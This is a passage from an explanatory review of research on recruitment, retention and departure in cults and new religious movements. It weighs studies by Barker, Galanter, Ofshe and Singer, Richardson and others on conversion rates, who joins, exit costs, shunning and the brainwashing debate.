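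Even at face value, the Brazilian result is much smaller than the one from Washington. Among people already taking lessons, a member's presence was associated with 1.8 times as many baptisms, while the Washington table shows a 500-fold difference between people met on doorsteps and people met in living rooms. The comparison is rough because the member at a Brazilian lesson was often a new acquaintance, and an old friend might have more influence. Still, it suggests that much of the Washington gap arose because the people in living rooms already differed from those on doorsteps.

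The gap narrows further when the groups being compared start at the same stage. In Santa Maria, each extra hundred contacts was associated with about 3.5 new people willing to take lessons, and the weekly averages give roughly 2.7 baptisms per hundred such people. Together, these rates imply about one baptism per thousand contacts, the same as for door-to-door calls in Washington. The close match is partly luck, since some of the Brazilian converts came through members and not from cold calls. If the same pattern held in Washington, most of the strangers who didn't join had refused at the door, and those who agreed to listen joined at a rate closer to 3%. That is still far below 50%, but the difference is less than 20-fold.

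The two studies disagree about referrals. Santa Maria's pairs received about 1.5 a week. If 7 or 8% of these had led to baptism, as in Washington, they would have produced about half of the pairs' baptisms, yet Poulsen found no increase in baptisms within four weeks of a referral. He takes this as a sign that friendships made during the lessons matter more than existing ones. It could also be that Brazilian members gave out names more casually, or that four weeks was too short a period to measure, since by his own account it commonly took six weeks to go from a first visit to baptism.

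### From the street to two years later

Contact with recruiters was common in some places. In spring 1980, the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Cynthia Hartley surveyed 1,000 students from 20 high schools in and around the San Francisco Bay Area, then a centre of such recruiting. They found that 54% of the students had been approached by a member of what they took to be a cult, and a quarter of those approached reported six or more approaches. Most encounters were in the street, and many were hardly attempts at recruitment. Of those approached, 73% said the person wanted a donation, and 43% thought the person was actively recruiting.

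Sixteen of the students said they currently belonged to such a group, and another 15 said they had left one. Sixteen is 3% of the number of students who had been approached, but we can't safely treat this as a conversion rate. The groups they named included the Ku Klux Klan and New Wave, so some of them were using the word "cult" loosely or not answering seriously. The survey also doesn't show whether anyone joined because a stranger approached them.

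About half of all the students would at least consider going to a cult meeting, counting those who were unsure or would go only with a friend, but only 2% said they would definitely go. Students who had never met a recruiter were more open to going than those who had (60% against 45%). Meeting recruiters may have put students off, or recruiters may have spent their time in places where students had already made up their minds.

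No one has followed a large group of people from a first approach in the street to membership two years later. We can piece together a rough picture of that path for the Unification Church, but only some of the steps were measured.

| Stage | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approached in the street | 10,000 | Chosen as a round number |
| Agree to hear more, for instance over dinner | 360 | Borrowed from Mormon figures |
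| Attend a weekend workshop | 90 | Assumed: one in four |
| Join for more than a week | 7 to 9 | Measured in London: 8 to 10% of guests |
| Still members after two years | 3 or 4 | Measured in London: just under 4% of guests |

The second step uses the Brazilian figure of 3.5% and a similar one from the United States. In *Bishops assuming responsibility for missionary work*, Church News reports that young Mormons and their leaders approached some 2,000 residents one morning, and 74 of them, or 3.7%, asked for missionaries to bring them a copy of the Book of Mormon. Neither figure measures how people respond to a dinner invitation from a friendly stranger who may not mention a church at all. The third step, the share of dinner guests who go on to a workshop, is a guess. If one in ten did, 10,000 approaches would produce one or two lasting members, and if half did, about seven.

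So the long-run rate is somewhere around one in several thousand people approached, or one in 25 people who gave up a weekend.

The funnel also gives a rough idea of how much time recruiting takes. Suppose a member can approach 20 people an hour. The street work then takes 500 hours. If each of the 90 workshop guests has a companion for 30 waking hours, the weekends take another 2,700 hours, not counting cooking and lectures. On these invented but not outlandish numbers, the group spends between 800 and 1,000 hours for each lasting member, mostly on guests who go home and don't come back.

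### The argument over 4%

When Barker did her research, many parents were being told that the church had used nearly irresistible and irreversible techniques on their grown-up children. Some parents paid tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members and locked them up until they gave up their faith. But Barker found that nine in ten guests had resisted, and that most of those who joined later left without anyone kidnapping them. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, concluded that mind control could hardly explain membership adequately. She also thought that deprogramming often made matters worse. A young person who would probably have left anyway might escape the deprogrammers, return to the group more committed, and stop trusting their parents.

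Opponents of the groups, including the psychologist Michael Langone, found the same figures alarming. They thought it remarkable that almost 4% of the people who attended one overnight Unification Church programme were still in the group two years later. By their account, only about 1% of the people at one of the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when he invited them to, and those who did went back to their families and jobs. The 4% who stayed in the Unification Church had become full-time missionaries.

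They have a point about the size of the commitment. If one in 25 guests at a weekend accounting course gave up a career and handed over their wages, people would want to know what happened there. The comparison with Graham is weaker. His audiences included many practising Christians, who had nothing to convert to, while the workshop guests had agreed to spend a whole weekend hearing about an unfamiliar movement. The weekend alone also can't explain two years of membership, because anyone still in the group in 1981 had spent those years sharing work and daily company with other members.

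Critics of Barker's conclusion also say that no serious proponent of mind control ever claimed that it works on everyone. On this view, mind control consists of certain conditions, such as isolation and constant supervision, regardless of how many people give in to them. This answers the objection about low conversion rates. But if no rate, however low, would be evidence against the theory, then a high rate isn't evidence for it, and its supporters have no reason to find 4% remarkable.

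The Canadian sociologist Stephen Kent offered a more useful version of the argument, saying that groups use brainwashing to keep members, not to recruit them. The workshop figures are barely relevant to that claim, because most guests left before anyone could try to keep them. Barker's two-year figure is more directly relevant. If more than half of the joiners left, the group did not have a reliable hold on the average recruit, though it may have had a strong hold on some who stayed.

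The London figures rule out a technique that overpowers almost anyone who spends a weekend with it. They don't show whether the weekend changed the minds of the few who joined, or whether those people would have joined something similar anyway. To find out, researchers would have to take people who had agreed to come, randomly send half to the workshop and half to an equally friendly weekend with no religion in it, and compare how many in each half had joined a demanding group two years later.

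## Do certain kinds of people join, or people at certain moments?

About one in ten of Barker's workshop guests joined, though all of them had much the same weekend. Luck must explain some of the difference, such as which member happened to sit beside a guest at dinner. Researchers have mostly tried to explain the rest by the guests' personalities or by what was happening in their lives at the time.

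If personality explains who joins, joiners have lasting traits that most people lack, such as suggestibility, dependence on others or a mental disorder. They should then differ from comparable non-joiners on tests taken years before they met the group, and the same people should join one group after another. If timing explains it, almost anyone might join when a friendly member appears soon after a move, a bereavement, a failed course or a break-up, even someone who might well have refused a year earlier. Joiners should then have fairly ordinary results on psychological tests, and joining should cluster in the months after such events.

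Personal traits and life events overlap. Someone who finds it hard to trust others may go through more break-ups, so what looks like the effect of an event may partly reflect a trait. Lofland and Stark included both kinds of cause in their model, and Breschel notes that researchers on both sides have drawn on it.

### What clinicians saw

The psychiatrist John Clark estimated in 1979 that about 40% of the recruits he had studied were essentially normal. The others had been disturbed and unhappy for years, and many of them had repeatedly sought conversions, as the personality explanation predicts. He attributed the normal recruits' conversions to aggressive recruiters or to "a normal painful crisis of maturation". The psychologist Margaret Singer, who also worked with former members, put the normal share at about 75%.

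Clinicians mostly see people who are in distress or whose families are, so both estimates probably make recruits look more disturbed than they were. Even so, Clark and Singer judged between two-fifths and three-quarters of them to be normal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people with a disorder join. The gap between their figures also suggests that such estimates depend heavily on who comes to the clinic and what the clinician counts as normal.

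Galanter and his colleagues gave a questionnaire to 237 members of the Unification Church, rather than studying people seen in a clinic. About 30% had sought professional help for emotional problems, and 6% had spent time in hospital for them. These figures are hard to interpret without the same figures for non-members of the same age and schooling. Willingness to seek help may also matter more than the problems themselves. Among equally unhappy people, those who see a therapist may be more likely to accept an invitation to a weekend of lectures on the purpose of life.

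Psychologists still tend to explain joining by personality. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026), in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, surveyed 232 Italian psychologists, who mainly described members of abusive groups as vulnerable, suggestible and in need of belonging. Nearly half had, through their work, met someone involved in such a group, but many had learned about the subject mostly from non-academic sources. From their own reading of the research, Tinelli and colleagues conclude only that not everyone who joins had a mental disorder beforehand. They give more weight to life transitions, personal crises, family conflict and a lack of support, but they also list a tendency towards emotional dependency, which is more a trait than a circumstance.

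People may explain cult membership by personality partly out of habit. Psychologists call the tendency to explain another person's behaviour by character and overlook the situation the fundamental attribution error. *Understanding Cult Membership* (Greiser, 2019) describes an experiment by Riggio and Garcia in which some students watched a documentary on the pressures at Jonestown, the settlement where more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died in 1978. Others heard a lecture on the attribution error or, as a control, on research methods. All the students then rated the causes of events in one person's day. Those who had seen the documentary or heard about the error gave less weight to personality than the control group did. The experiment shows that the habit can change, but it did not examine what Jones's followers were like before they met him.

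### Remembered childhoods

The case for personality looks stronger when researchers ask about childhood. *Change of Mind or Heart?* (Ullman, 1979) compared religious converts with non-converts. The converts reported more stressful and traumatic childhoods, though they were looking back after they had converted. An especially large number said that their father had been absent or that they had been in conflict with him.

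Buxant and Saroglou (2007), in *Joining and leaving a new religious movement*, asked similar questions in Belgium. They interviewed 20 former members of various movements, 16 of whom also returned a questionnaire, and compared the answers with those of 113 current members and with figures for the general population. Former members recalled less secure attachment to their parents (less confidence that a parent would comfort and support them) than current members, who recalled less secure attachment than the general population. Members also reported upsetting events and few social relationships before they joined, so the results give some support to both explanations.

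The study's details make these findings less persuasive. The researchers found their former members through posters, a free newspaper and websites meant to help victims of cults, which people who left without regrets would have had little reason to visit. Six of the 20 had been in the group before they were 18 because their parents had chosen it, so an insecure childhood can't explain why they joined, and life in the group might even have caused the insecurity. The former members had belonged for an average of 17 years and had left an average of eight years before the interviews, so many were describing a time about 25 years earlier. The general-population figures came from several older studies rather than one matched sample.

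Current and former members both have reasons to remember their lives before joining as bleak. Snow and Phillips found that converts learn to retell their earlier lives as worse than they seemed at the time. A former member has to explain how a sensible person came to join, and "I was lonely" is an easier answer than "I believed it". Both motives bias memory in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

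For *Cult membership* (2017), Rousselet and colleagues interviewed 31 former cult members in France to find out what had made them vulnerable to joining. They saw similarities with addiction, including continuing despite the harm. The addiction parallel may help explain why people stay, but the study had no comparison group, so the interviews cannot show what made them join.

Most of the research has this problem. *Former Members' Perceptions of Cult Involvement* (2007) points out that writers have often repeated the same supposed risk factors based on little data, and that it is hard to study members before they join.

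### Comparisons with people who stayed out

A few studies did include people who had not joined. In 1977 the sociologist Max Heirich compared Catholics who had taken up charismatic prayer, which includes speaking in tongues, with Catholics who had not. The converts often reported stress beforehand, but so did the others, so stress explained little about who converted. Friends and contact with members mattered more, though mainly for people who were already looking for religious answers. The converts remained Catholics and mostly kept their ordinary lives, so the result may not apply to groups that ask people to give up their jobs and move in.

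Barker compared Unification Church members with workshop guests who had not joined and with people of similar age and background who had never attended. The most troubled and easily led guests tended not to join, or to leave soon afterwards, which is the opposite of what we would expect if vulnerability were the main cause. Many of those who stayed came from fairly happy, conventional homes and wanted to do something useful with their lives. This is strong evidence against the idea that recruits are weak-willed. It does not show that personality is irrelevant, since idealism is a trait too, and a church that expected long days of fundraising may not have tried very hard to keep people who couldn't manage them.

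The answer can depend on the comparison group. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) compared people who had undergone a spiritual conversion with people whose religious life had changed without a conversion and people whose religious life had not changed. The converts' earlier experiences differed clearly from those of the unchanged group, but hardly differed from those of people who had changed without converting. If the researchers had compared converts only with the unchanged group, they might have concluded that a troubled past leads to conversion, when it seems to go with religious change of any kind.

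Some findings still support the idea that converts are more distressed than other people. In the 2020 survey reported in *Religiosity and Mental Health*, people who had converted to religion had about 2.9 times the odds of depression and 4.3 times the odds of anxiety, compared with people who had always been non-religious. Only 60 of the 1,795 respondents were converts, and the true ratio for anxiety could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.3. The converts had also joined any religion, not necessarily a high-demand group. Because the researchers questioned everyone only once, the anxiety may have come before the conversion or after it, or something else may have caused both.

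### Loose ties and free evenings

By 1980 some sociologists had begun to shift their attention from recruits' feelings to their social ties. In *Social Networks and Social Movements*, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) argued that a person's chance of joining a movement depends mainly on having a tie to a member, whether an old friend or a new one, and on lacking rival ties, such as a spouse, a demanding job or friends who would object. The lack of rival ties overlaps with structural availability.

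The two conditions are largely compatible, because the influence of a recruit's friends depends on what they think of the group. According to *Patterns Of Movement Recruitment*, scholars of political movements stress dense networks, while sociologists of religion stress the lack of a substantial network around the recruit. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, likewise report wide agreement that people mostly come to take part in protests through others they know. A student will probably go to a demonstration if all their housemates are going, but one who is interested in the Unification Church will hear frequent objections from housemates who think it is sinister.

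Availability matters less in groups such as Nichiren Shoshu, whose members could keep their jobs and friends. The best evidence that availability matters is still Galanter's comparison of workshop guests, in which those who joined had fewer outside ties. All of them had attended a workshop, so the difference cannot be explained simply by who had met the recruiters.

Turning points probably matter mainly because they create this freedom. Lofland and Stark thought that turning points also made people more aware of their problems and readier to act on them. Most of those they recorded were moves, lost jobs, or finishing, failing or leaving school. One convert had just left high school at 17, and two were college students in their last term with only vague plans. Illness and the end of a marriage were less common. Finishing school ends a fixed schedule and separates friends, but it isn't a misfortune,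 so the pattern fits availability somewhat better than suffering.

The turning points may also reflect little more than the converts' ages. Most were under 35, and people of that age often finish courses, change jobs and move house. If a researcher counts any such change within a year or two of joining as a turning point, nearly every young adult will have one. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would check whether each joiner had more upheaval in the three months before joining than in the same three months a year earlier. That would rule out stable personality as the explanation, because it compares each person with themselves.

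Even the typical age of joiners depends on which groups a researcher reaches. Conway, Siegelman and Coggins surveyed 426 former members in the 1980s and found that they had joined at an average age of 21. Of these, 44% came from the Unification Church, which was then recruiting heavily among college students. Langone's later survey of about 300 people from 101 groups found an average of nearly 25, and only 43% had been students when they joined. The difference probably reflects where recruiters went more than any age at which people are especially easy to recruit.

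### Could a recruiter tell who will join?

In an invented example, a city has 100,000 young adults, 30,000 of whom have had a serious upheaval in the past year. Of the 100,000, 100 join a high-demand group, and 60 of these joiners later tell an interviewer that they had been going through an upheaval.

| Invented example | Recent upheaval | No recent upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 30,000 | 70,000 |
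| Joined | 60 | 40 |
| Chance of joining | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,750 |

In this city, upheaval makes joining three and a half times as likely. But if 60,000 of the young adults had been through an upheaval, the chance of joining would be one in 1,000 with or without one. The interviewer would hear the same 60 stories in either case, and could only tell the difference by finding out how many of the people who did not join had also been through an upheaval.

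The example also shows why a real risk factor can be a poor guide for a recruiter. Even in the first city, someone who approached only people in upheaval would fail 499 times out of 500. The odds are better later in the process. If the same 100 joiners came from 1,000 workshop guests instead of 100,000 young adults, and 300 of those guests were in upheaval, one in five guests in upheaval would join, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. A recruiter could then reasonably spend more time with the guests in upheaval, though most of them still wouldn't join.

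Overall, the evidence favours circumstances over personality, but by less than some sociologists have suggested. Both the clinicians' own estimates and Barker's comparison count against the claim that most joiners are mentally ill or weak-willed. The best-supported explanations are ties to members and freedom from other ties. The evidence that crises cause people to join is weaker, because it relies largely on memory and because crises are so common. Joiners probably do differ from other people in some lasting ways, mainly in already being interested in religious answers, and perhaps in having had an insecure childhood.

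Researchers could get much better evidence only by questioning people before recruiters reached them. If one in 1,000 later joined, they would need 100,000 participants to get 100 joiners, which may be why nobody seems to have tried. Questioning workshop guests on arrival would cost far less, because about one in ten guests joined in Barker's study, so 1,000 guests would yield about 100 joiners. But it would not show what had made those people accept the invitation.

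Recruiters can learn a good deal about who is likely to join by watching what people do. Galanter found that guests who stayed on after the first two days were more than three times as likely to join as guests overall, about as big a difference as upheaval makes in the invented city. A recruiter needs no questionnaire or knowledge of the guests' childhoods to see who stays, but does have to spend a weekend with them first.

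## What keeps members in, and why do many leave anyway?

A guest who dislikes a weekend workshop can leave when it ends, but after two years of shared meals and pooled wages, a member may have no other home. Much of this dependence on the group develops through decisions that seemed small at the time.

### Requests that grow

In *Attacks on Peripheral versus Central Elements of Self* (1986), the sociologist Richard Ofshe and the psychologist Margaret Singer, who worked with former members, describe a typical sequence. A group first offers something the newcomer already wants, such as an exercise class, relief from an illness or a spiritual path. Once friendships have formed, the group asks for more. The newcomer might move into a shared house, take a job in the group's business, leave college or hand over savings. Someone who has done all of these would lose their home, work and money together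 if the group expelled them.

People may agree to a large request partly because they have agreed to a small one. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns, and about 17% agreed. Among householders whom they had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign on the same subject, 76% agreed. Later experiments mostly found much smaller effects, and displaying a sign is a far smaller commitment than giving up a career. Ofshe and Singer's explanation is that people infer their beliefs partly from their own behaviour. A member who has spent a year defending the doctrine to strangers has some reason to conclude that she believes it.

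They also report that one organisation selling mass training courses said 25% of those who began its first course later worked for it unpaid, including as recruiters. That is a higher share than joined after the workshops Barker studied, but unpaid work can last anywhere from one evening to several years.

In the classic study of sacrifice, *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. Nine lasted at least 33 years, and the other 21 lasted less than 16. The long-lived communes more often asked members to give up pleasures, such as alcohol or sex, and to invest property and labour they could not get back. In 1818 the Harmony Society, a celibate German community, burned its record of members' original contributions, which made it harder for anyone who left to claim a share. Kanter thought that sacrifice makes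 members value their membership more, and that investment gives them a stake they would lose by leaving.

Kanter, however, measured how long communes survived, not how long members stayed. A commune with high turnover can last for decades if it keeps recruiting. Strict demands may also deter half-hearted people from joining, which would make a group more committed without increasing any member's commitment. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested whether demanding rules helped 83 nineteenth-century communes last. Religious communes with more demanding rules lasted longer, but secular ones did not. Sacrifice doesn't seem to bind people much unless they share a belief that makes it worthwhile.

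### Isolation, monitoring and silence

A group can isolate its members without forbidding them anything. Meetings on five evenings a week leave little time for old friends, and a member who expects the world to end soon may find it awkward to talk to them. Ofshe and Singer argue that as these friendships fade, the group becomes the member's only source of approval, and members judge themselves only by its standards. But members can be committed without being isolated, since the most active Nichiren Shoshu members kept their outside friends. Isolation matters more when outsiders would object to what the group asks of its members.

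Some leaders do forbid members to move away. One person told the Victorian inquiry that some members wanted to live near their children or grandchildren, but the group would have expelled them for moving. When this person's household planned to move, a leader barred them from the weekend meetings. He rang on the Tuesday to ask what they had decided, and seemed shocked that they still intended to go.

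Monitoring helps leaders catch people who break rules, but it may matter more for keeping doubters from finding each other. The encyclopedia entry *Extreme Influence*, which follows Ofshe and Singer's approach, describes groups whose members must confess critical thoughts to those in authority and report any doubts they hear from others. The groups call such reporting helping a colleague to progress, and may punish a member who fails to do it. If 30 of a group's 50 members privately think the leader is a fraud but none of them dares to say so, each may believe that the other 49 are loyal.

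The entry's best evidence is the collapse of a large psychotherapy community whose members had put up with assault, public humiliation, and sexual and financial exploitation. When the leaders allowed several hundred members to speak openly at a meeting, the members discovered how many others shared their objections, and they rebelled. This is only one case, and leaders who allow such a meeting may already be losing control. But the rebellion is hard to explain if the members had all sincerely approved of their treatment.

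Phones have made it easier to monitor members. People who wrote to the Victorian committee described parents who kept tracking apps on their adult children's phones, and a church that only let members use phones and computers bought from its business arm with monitoring software installed. One member of that church got around this by secretly keeping a second phone and going online under a false name.

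Groups also control information by teaching members how to interpret their own doubts. According to *Extreme Influence*, a religious group may treat doubt as sin or the work of demons, while a therapeutic group treats it as a sign that the patient is still ill. Wendy Jasper told the Victorian inquiry about a coaching programme in which any criticism meant that the critic had personal "blocks" to work through. A member who accepts this can't easily use a bad experience as evidence against the teaching, because they have learned to see the experience as their own fault.

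### Fear and the cost of leaving

Exit costs are what a member loses by leaving. Some are practical, such as a home or a job, and some exist only for people who accept the doctrine. A member who believes that everyone outside the group will die in the apocalypse has a strong reason to stay even if nobody would try to stop her. Such a belief also makes a degree or a pension seem pointless, so she may have few qualifications and no savings if she later changes her mind.

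Shunning means that members cut off contact with someone who has left or been expelled. The Parliament of Victoria committee found that it is often the most powerful psychological control these groups have. It punishes the person who leaves and warns everyone who remains. Relatives may join in to avoid being shunned themselves. Thomas Beanlands told the inquiry that when his sister left their group, his parents wrote to him that they felt she had died. The family cut her out of their will and missed her wedding and the birth of her first child.

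Being shunned is worse for members who have more loved ones in the group. This may be one reason why, in the doomsday sect that Bainbridge and Stark studied, close relatives of the leaders left far less often than members with no family in the group. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference came from fear of losing relatives and how much from enjoying their company.

The inquiry's anonymous questionnaire shows how often people who had been harmed remembered such pressures. In the Parliament of Victoria summary, these were the shares who said that each had occurred in the group:

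- pressure to remain, or fear of punishment for leaving, 81.7%;
- fear-based teachings or apocalyptic beliefs, 81.4%;
- isolation from family and friends, 77.9%;
- surveillance or monitoring, 55.5%;
- financial control or exploitation, 51.7%.

We cannot use these figures, or the questionnaire's other answers, to estimate how common the pressures are in high-demand groups generally. The form listed 13 kinds of harm to tick and no benefits. Respondents reported whether a behaviour had occurred, not whether it had stopped anyone from leaving. Many were former members, so the pressure had not kept them in permanently, though it may have delayed their departure by years.

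### People born into a group

An adult recruit usually had school friends, a job and opinions of their own before joining. Someone born into a group never agreed to join and may have none of these to go back to. The Victorian committee argued that words like "recruitment" and "membership" are misleading for children, and that adults who grew up in such a group have to build an identity when they leave, often for the first time.

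People who grew up in a group can also lose more by leaving than recruits do. A recruit of two years may lose some savings and a circle of fairly new friends, while a 20-year-old raised in the group may lose both parents, every sibling and every friend. One woman told the inquiry that her group had discouraged girls from higher education, so she gave up university to work in the family business. After her divorce she could find only minimum-wage jobs elsewhere. Another former member, aged 31, said she didn't really know how to make friends because she had spent her life practising not to.

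Many people raised in demanding groups leave. In the Pew Research Center's 2014 survey of religion in the United States, only 34% of adults who had grown up as Jehovah's Witnesses still identified as such. Among the Amish, a rural Christian people who live apart from modern society, about 85% of children join the church as adults. Both groups shun some of those who leave, but formally only those who have been baptised, so a teenager who leaves before baptism has less to lose. Shunning alone therefore can't explain why the Amish keep so many more of their children. The Amish also offer land, work and a large family nearby, and their schooling ends at about 14, which leaves fewer ways to earn a living elsewhere.

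### The brainwashing dispute

People can stay in a group for the same reasons they stay in bad jobs, so nothing described so far requires a special theory of the mind. The brainwashing dispute is about whether some groups also change members' thinking so deeply that staying is no longer really their own decision.

The idea comes from studies of political re-education in China after the 1949 revolution. Lifton interviewed Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and Chinese people who had been through "revolutionary universities", which many had entered willingly. He identified eight features of such places, including control of communication, constant confession, a doctrine that nobody may question, and stock phrases that replace thought. The psychologist Edgar Schein divided the process into three stages. In "unfreezing", the people in charge attack a person's confidence in who they are,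 for instance by making them feel guilty about their past. In the change stage, the person can escape this treatment by learning the doctrine and showing enthusiasm for it. In "refreezing", the person receives approval and status for the new behaviour for as long as they remain.

Ofshe and Singer thought that some modern groups had gone further than the Chinese programmes, which mostly attacked people's political and social views. The newer groups also attacked intimate matters, such as childhood memories, family relations and sexual experience, with techniques borrowed from psychotherapy. Some used hypnosis, or courses that kept people in a state of strong emotion for days. Ofshe and Singer cited psychiatrists' reports on seven people, only one with a history of mental disorder, who broke down during or soon after a mass training course. The reports show that serious harm can follow such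 a course, but we can't tell whether seven breakdowns were more than expected without knowing how many people took it.

Defenders of the idea also claim less for it than its popular reputation suggests. *Extreme Influence* says there is no evidence that thought reform can destroy a person's will, and judges the programmes "abject failures" at changing beliefs permanently. Most people who adopt the new beliefs hold them only while everyone around them supports them. Ofshe and Singer likewise observed that former members' faith in the ideology often fades quickly, leaving them puzzled about why they went along with it. They claim that a well-run programme can get extraordinary obedience from people while they stay in it.

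The sociologist James Richardson argues in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions* (1993) that the original brainwashing research was thin. Lifton studied 40 people and described only 11 in detail, and Schein's early work covered 15 American civilians. Richardson also draws on Dick Anthony and Thomas Robbins, who argued that Lifton and Schein had left room for people to resist, while later writers such as Singer and Ofshe treated people almost as robots. If groups had such powerful techniques, Richardson adds, they should be large and keep their members, yet most are small and lose them quickly. Barker used her workshop figures to make much the same argument.

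This reasoning works well against the popular version of the theory. In one survey Richardson cites, 43% of 1,000 New York residents agreed that a person must be brainwashed to leave organised religion for a cult. The reasoning works less well against *Extreme Influence*, which already accepts that participants have to be attracted first and that the effects fade outside the group. Richardson also cites studies in which members reported less distress and drug use after joining. But a group can relieve someone's loneliness and still punish them for leaving, so those findings don't settle whether members stay freely.

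Former members' own views don't settle it either. Of the Victorian respondents, 82% ticked "mind control techniques or indoctrination", but the form supplied the phrase, and indoctrination can mean little more than intensive teaching. Richardson cites research showing that deprogrammed people often adopt their deprogrammers' explanation of what happened, which usually includes brainwashing. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left one of three controversial movements on their own. About two-thirds felt wiser for the experience, and only 9% said they had been duped or brainwashed. But people who choose to leave may also prefer an account in which they were always in control.

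### The psychologists' verdict that wasn't

Both sides wanted the support of the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. One of its boards had set up a task force under Singer, which made its case in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, 1986). The first reaction was friendly. In December 1986 an association official told the task force that most board members thought the report was good, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope (Thomas, 1986, *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*).

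The board then sent the report to two outside experts, who reviewed it harshly. Jeffrey Fisher, a social psychologist, called it unscientific in tone and said that no good, hard data existed on the subject. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi tended to agree that the gurus were dishonest, but thought psychology could not yet support that judgement, and that "brainwashing" explained nothing. The board refused to accept the report in the American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987), dated 11 May, because it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board added that it had too little information to take a position on the issue.

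Meanwhile, the American Psychological Association had become involved in the Molko case, a California lawsuit by former members against the Unification Church. In February 1987 it joined a group of scholars in a brief to the court. That spring its directors voted narrowly to withdraw. The association later explained that this was partly because the task force had not finished its work.

The May memorandum shows that Singer's task force failed to persuade the board or its reviewers, despite having every chance to make its case. Opponents of the brainwashing theory later described the memorandum as a verdict against the theory. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a report presented in Washington in 1997 that said the board had concluded that mind control theories were not part of accepted psychological science, but the memorandum does not contain that conclusion.

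### From joining to leaving

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to save the idea of brainwashing by using it to explain why members stay. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) treats brainwashing as only one of several things that make it hard to leave a group people have formally joined by choice. Low joining rates don't count against this version of the theory, or against Stephen Kent's, because both are about keeping members.

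Zablocki defined an exit cost as what it would take to get a person to leave. If a member would go for $10,000 this year but only for $100,000 next year, her exit cost has risen. He predicted that after successful brainwashing, a member would feel panic at the thought of separation, and so would obey without much supervision. A group should therefore bother with a brainwashing programme only if

savings on supervision > cost of running the programme.

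The theory can be tested because it predicts that groups whose members work alone or far away, where supervision is difficult, will use such programmes more than groups whose members all live in one house.

Anthony replied that Zablocki still had no test for whether a member's belief or conduct was involuntary. In a rebuttal, Zablocki (2005) divided Anthony's critique into 98 propositions and concluded that none was a relevant and factually correct objection to his theory. That seems too generous to his own work. The amount of money a person would want in exchange for leaving can rise because of love as well as fear. A contented wife of ten years would probably want far more to leave her husband than she would have after ten months, and might panic at the thought of losing him, but nobody would say that he had brainwashed her.

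Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, blame disputes about brainwashing partly on sociology's lack of shared basic theories, which leaves more room for political and ideological values. The practical barriers to leaving are easier to agree on, because an investigator can find out whether a group shuns people who leave, owns their homes or keeps their savings without deciding whether it brainwashed them.

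### How many leave, and why

Studies of how many members leave differ in design, but all show that leaving is common. In Barker's London study, more than half of those who joined had left within two years. The Canadian psychiatrist Saul Levine studied hundreds of young people who had joined many kinds of communal groups, and reported in *Radical Departures* (1984) that more than 90% returned home within two years. His sample was not random, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general pattern.

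Frederick Bird and William Reimer avoided that problem by surveying the general population of Montreal. In *Participation Rates in New Religious and Para-Religious Movements* (1982), they found that about three-quarters of those who had ever taken part in such movements no longer did. But many of them had only attended something like a meditation or yoga course, which is easy to give up, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people leave groups that demand a person's whole life.

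Wright's interviews suggest why people leave such demanding groups. Some had spent time away and come to see the group differently. Others had formed a close relationship, often a romance, that the leaders did not control, and the couple might then leave together. Some lost heart because the world was not changing as promised, and others saw leaders break the rules they imposed on everyone else. In most of these cases, the mechanisms described above had failed. A couple who trust each other, for example, can share their doubts without anyone reporting them.

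A group can have high turnover and still have a strong hold on a minority of its members. Suppose a group has 100 recruits, of whom 80 are loosely attached and 20 are firmly attached. Each year, half of the remaining loosely attached members leave, but only 5% of the remaining firmly attached members do. The second column of the table shows how many members would remain. The third shows how many would remain in a group that loses the same number in the first two years but in which everyone is equally likely to leave.

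| Years after joining | Mixed group | Everyone equally attached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 | 18 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 |

Real groups look more like the mixed one. Many recruits leave early, yet the Belgian former members whom Buxant and Saroglou interviewed had belonged for 17 years on average, though some had grown up in their groups. The evidence suggests that high-demand groups have a weak hold on most adults who try them and a strong hold on some. It is much less clear what keeps that second set of people in. Some of the 12 people still in the invented group after ten years might be happy and others too frightened to leave, but the numbers would be the same whatever their reasons for staying.

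## Why do most new religious movements stay small?

A group that loses most of its recruits within a few years has to replace them before it can grow at all. In any year,

members at the end = members at the start + converts + births − departures − deaths.

In one year, a hypothetical group of 1,000 members wins 100 converts and 10 children are born into it, but 90 members leave and 10 die. Despite all its recruiting, the group has grown by only 1%.

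### Forty per cent a decade

Growth doesn't have to be fast to produce a very large religion, provided it continues for long enough. Rodney Stark showed this with the rise of Christianity. Historians had long assumed that only mass conversions could have made Christianity as large as it was by the early fourth century. Stark, in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, starts with 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and asks how fast they must have multiplied to reach about 6 million by 300. The answer is 40% a decade, or about 3.4% a year:

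members after n decades = 1,000 × 1.4^n

This gives 6.3 million after 26 decades and about 34 million after 31, in AD 350.

At that rate, 1,000 Christians would gain only 34 people in the first year, after allowing for deaths and departures. They could have found that many among their relatives and neighbours without preaching to a crowd, so mass conversions weren't necessary. The totals for AD 40 and 300 are guesses, because nobody counted Christians then, and the calculation can't show that growth was steady.

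The result depends heavily on the rate and on how long it lasts.

| Growth per decade | Members after 10 decades | Members after 31 decades |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,200 | 285,000 |
| 30% | 13,800 | 3.4 million |
| 40% | 28,900 | 34 million |

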